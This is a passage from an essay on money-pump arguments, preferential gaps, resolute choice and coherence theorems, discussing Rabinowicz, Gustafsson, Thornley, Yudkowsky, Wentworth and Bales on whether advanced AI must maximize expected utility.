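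Rabinowicz doesn't think this makes cyclic preferences irrational, since people can lose money in the same way through reasonable beliefs. In a simplified version of his example, someone has good evidence that a claim is 75% likely, but knows that brainwashing will leave her only 50% confident tomorrow. A bookmaker sells her a ticket for $15 today that pays $20 if the claim is true, then buys it back for $10 tomorrow, so she loses $5. If he is going to make tomorrow's offer whatever she does, refusing today's ticket doesn't improve her prospects. The example is a good reply to a philosopher who treats every exploitable attitude as irrational. But having good reasons wouldn't protect an agent in training, because the training algorithm penalizes the loss either way.

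### Sticking to a plan

The philosopher Ned McClennen recommends resolute choice. A resolute agent picks the outcome it thinks best from all those it could reach, then carries out the plan that leads there, even if it is tempted to deviate. Against the persistent trader, it might plan to swap A for C and stop. It would then refuse B, which it would have accepted without a plan. It would never plan to end up with A less three cents, because it could have A for nothing.

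To make such a plan, the agent has to choose from A, B and C together, and its preferences between pairs don't determine that choice. Rabinowicz calls a cycle "vicious" if the agent can't make the choice at all, in which case a resolute agent has no plan to follow.

Gustafsson asks why the resolute agent refuses B. If it still prefers B to C, it acts against its own preference, which he considers irrational. If it has come to prefer C, it has escaped by giving up its cyclic preferences, so the money-pump argument succeeds. If it cares about keeping to its plan for the plan's own sake, he thinks that preference is unreasonable, because whatever reasons it had for adopting the plan no longer apply. A developer could ignore the first and third objections, since a program can stick to its plans whether or not doing so is rational. The second matters more here because it describes an agent that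 exploitation has made more coherent.

A plan also protects the agent only against offers it expects. If it plans for a single swap and three unexpected traders arrive one after another, it can lose three cents as before. To be safe from everyone, it needs a rule for every swap that anyone might offer. Suppose the rule depends only on what the agent holds and what the trader offers, and no series of accepted swaps ever leads back to the start. Then we can number the options so that each accepted swap moves the agent to a higher number. This is close to having a utility function, but the agent might still refuse to swap two options in either direction, even when the trader adds a little money.

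### Options the agent never ranks

Suppose an agent owns a piano and has no preference between keeping it and trading it for a boat. Making either one worth $100 less doesn't give the agent a preference. Gustafsson calls this a preferential gap. It violates completeness, one of the four axioms of expected utility, although the agent's preferences contain no cycle.

A trader offers the agent the boat for its piano. The agent has no objection and accepts. The trader then offers the piano back for the boat and $100, and the agent again has no objection and accepts. It now has its piano back but has lost $100. But it could have refused either trade without acting against any preference, so the trader can't count on making money.

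The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. This rule removes the risk. When the agent took the boat, it turned down the piano. It can't then accept the piano less $100, so it keeps the boat.

If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it foresees the offers, this rule never makes it act against a preference. The agent gives up the piano only if at least one later outcome is not worse than the piano, so the rule always leaves it something to choose. That outcome can't be worse than one the rule forbids, because forbidden outcomes are worse than the piano, and by transitivity it would be too.

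Both assumptions matter. If the agent swaps the piano for the boat and then unexpectedly has to choose between the piano less $100 and the piano less $200, the rule allows neither. The rule does stop the pump for the cyclic agent, because after swapping A for C the agent can't take B, which is worse than A. But like the resolute agent, it has to refuse B even though it prefers B to C.

### Is there a coherence theorem?

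Thornley used the rule in a 2023 argument that there are no coherence theorems. He meant that no theorem proves that an agent must maximize expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if the agent could have followed another that would leave it better off in some way it cares about and worse off in none.

He went through the theorems that AI researchers usually cite. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's start from axioms and don't mention losses. The Dutch book theorems do, but they constrain probabilities, not preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It proves, roughly, that a policy is undominated only if it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

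Yudkowsky replied that money pumps can supply the missing assumptions. He would charge an agent with cyclic preferences a penny for each swap. If an agent had no preference between two goods because it couldn't compare them, it wouldn't object to a swap in either direction, so he could choose the direction that helped him complete a pump. He said that adding these two steps to the complete class theorem gives a coherence theorem.

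Thornley answered that an agent following his rule would object. He added that a money pump against cyclic preferences doesn't show that preferences must be transitive, since an agent might prefer A to B and B to C but be unable to compare A and C. Yudkowsky compared this defence to pointing at a rock, which nobody can exploit because it doesn't want anything, and asked for an example of a powerful agent that was incoherent but didn't pursue dominated strategies. Thornley said that the agent could be arbitrarily powerful and still be unable to compare some of its options.

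Thornley is right about what the theorems state, and Yudkowsky's trader makes money only if the agent accepts every swap it doesn't object to. A better pump for completeness comes from Gustafsson. The agent holds the piano, and the trader makes up to four offers:

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Piano, less $100 | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Piano, less $200 | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Boat | Offer 4 |
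| 4 | Boat, less $100 | Piano |

At the fourth offer, the agent might choose either way. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave it with the boat less $100, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to the boat, so a cautious agent takes the boat. The second offer is then a choice between the piano less $200 and the boat, and the agent might again choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore cost it $200 instead of $100, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers, so it pays the $100, although it could have kept the piano for nothing.

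The argument needs the assumption that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. Thornley's rule violates this assumption because it makes the agent's options depend on what it has already refused. An agent that has refused the boat can't later accept the boat less $100, and one that has refused to pay $100 can't later pay $200. Under this rule, refusing the first offer can lead only to the piano or the boat, so the agent has no reason to pay.

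Gustafsson would say that an option the agent can no longer have is a sunk cost and shouldn't affect its choice. Even if he is right about rationality, an agent can be trained to take such options into account, which would save it $100. If the rule works, it also weakens his money-pump arguments for transitivity and independence, because they assume completeness.

But the rule depends on memory. A trader could offer a language model the boat in one conversation and sell the piano back to it in another, where the model has no record of the first trade. The model could protect itself without memory by ranking the boat above the piano less $100. It could also refuse every swap except for something it strictly prefers, which would protect it without closing the gap.

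The rule can also make an agent act as if its preferences were complete. After giving up the piano, the agent treats the boat as better than the piano less $100. If it foresees the whole series of offers and no chance is involved, it ends up with an option that comes first in at least one complete ranking consistent with its preferences. Another agent with the same preferences might end up with a different option.

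### A committee with vetoes

The AI researcher John Wentworth once argued that markets and committees are good examples of agents that are safe from exploitation but don't have a utility function. In his later pizza example, he and David Lorell share a pizza and get these utilities from the toppings:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |

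John and David swap pizzas only if both prefer the new one. They would swap mushroom for pepperoni, but John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. If each veto meant that the two pizzas were equally good, mushroom and pepperoni would have to be equally good too, and they aren't. But nobody can money-pump them, because every swap makes both of them better off.

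Without the veto, a group can be exploited even if none of its members has cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz describes a couple who share property that either spouse can trade alone. Of three goods, the wife ranks y first, x second and z last, while her husband prefers z to y. If they start with x, a trader can charge her to swap it for y, charge him to swap y for z, and then charge her to swap z back for x.

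Wentworth changed his mind about committees after a debate with Nate Soares, another AI researcher. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* recreates the debate. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that a committee with vetoes misses out on gains. Suppose that half the time John and David have mushroom and somebody offers anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and somebody offers pepperoni. They refuse both swaps, so David's average utility is 2 and John's is 1.5. If each agreed in advance not to use his veto, they would have anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. David's average would rise to 2.5 and John's to 2.

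If the second situation comes up three times as often as the first, this contract lowers David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a random draw when the contract is signed, which gives David only a one-third chance of losing his veto. On average, the committee then gets anchovy as often as before and pepperoni in place of mushroom, which raises both members' averages by 0.25. Whichever way the draw goes, the committee now acts on a single ranking, with anchovy and pepperoni tied if David keeps his veto. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps in their preferences have a reason to fill them.

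They acknowledge that the argument is unfinished. It assumes that both members expect the same offers, and that they plan ahead when signing the contract but not when trading. Thornley objected to the second assumption. An agent with the committee's preferences that planned ahead when trading could accept both swaps without a contract, since it has no preference against either. It would get the same pizzas and keep the gaps in its preferences, though on these offers it would behave as if it ranked pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

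In Wentworth and Lorell's argument, the pressure toward completeness comes from gains the committee misses, and an exploiter has no reason to correct that failure. An attacker that earns points for taking the committee's money would find nothing to take. To correct it, a developer would have to penalize the committee for not making swaps it should have made, or someone would have to sell it the contract for a share of the gains.

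### What Bales concludes

Bales examines the argument that advanced AI will maximize expected utility because it will avoid exploitation. He rejects all three of its premises.

The first premise is that exploiters can punish violations of every axiom. Bales says that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of some disaster, a 1% chance, or any other chance, however small. That may be unwise, but the penny buys a lower risk of disaster, so the agent has no guaranteed loss. Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds as a way to predict how an AI will behave, though he doesn't argue for this.

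The second premise is that advanced AI won't be exploitable. Bales points out that company boards face strong competition and still decide by majority vote, which can give a board cyclic preferences even if none of its members has them. Removing inconsistencies also takes computing power and effort that could go into something more useful, such as understanding the stock market better. An AI with cyclic preferences might not want to build a coherent successor. If it prefers C to A and its successor prefers A to C, the successor will spend resources getting the option the first AI likes less.

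Bales rejects the stronger argument, but he thinks the threat of exploitation will push advanced AI towards approximating an agent that nobody can exploit, especially in situations that it is likely to meet and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. This is compatible with a trained agent that handles familiar trades consistently but still has preference cycles and gaps elsewhere.

The third premise is that learning that an AI maximizes expected utility would be informative. Bales argues that it wouldn't be, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function, a point Rohin Shah had made about AI in 2018.

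### Deciding what counts as an outcome

In Bales's example, an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent may be getting what it wants each time, even though the trades look like a money pump. Perhaps it values a banana more than an apple at the first trade, a carrot more than a banana at the second, and an apple more than a carrot at the third.

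The same move would make every agent in this section an expected utility maximizer. Thornley's agent can treat "the piano less $100, after giving up the piano" as a different outcome from "the piano less $100" and rank it below the boat. A resolute agent can give extra utility to outcomes that fit its plan. If outcomes consist only of the goods and money the agent ends up with, neither description is possible, and Thornley's agent still has a gap between the piano and the boat.

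Gustafsson limits the move by treating two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them, but this reopens the question of what an agent may reasonably care about. A developer can settle the matter more simply by deciding in advance what counts as a loss. If she scores attacks by how much money they take, the apple trader's attack scores three cents, regardless of how the agent viewed the carrots.

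Bales adds that researchers would need to know something about the AI's utility function before they could predict what it would do. He suggests that they might then learn more from its goals than from the expected utility formula.
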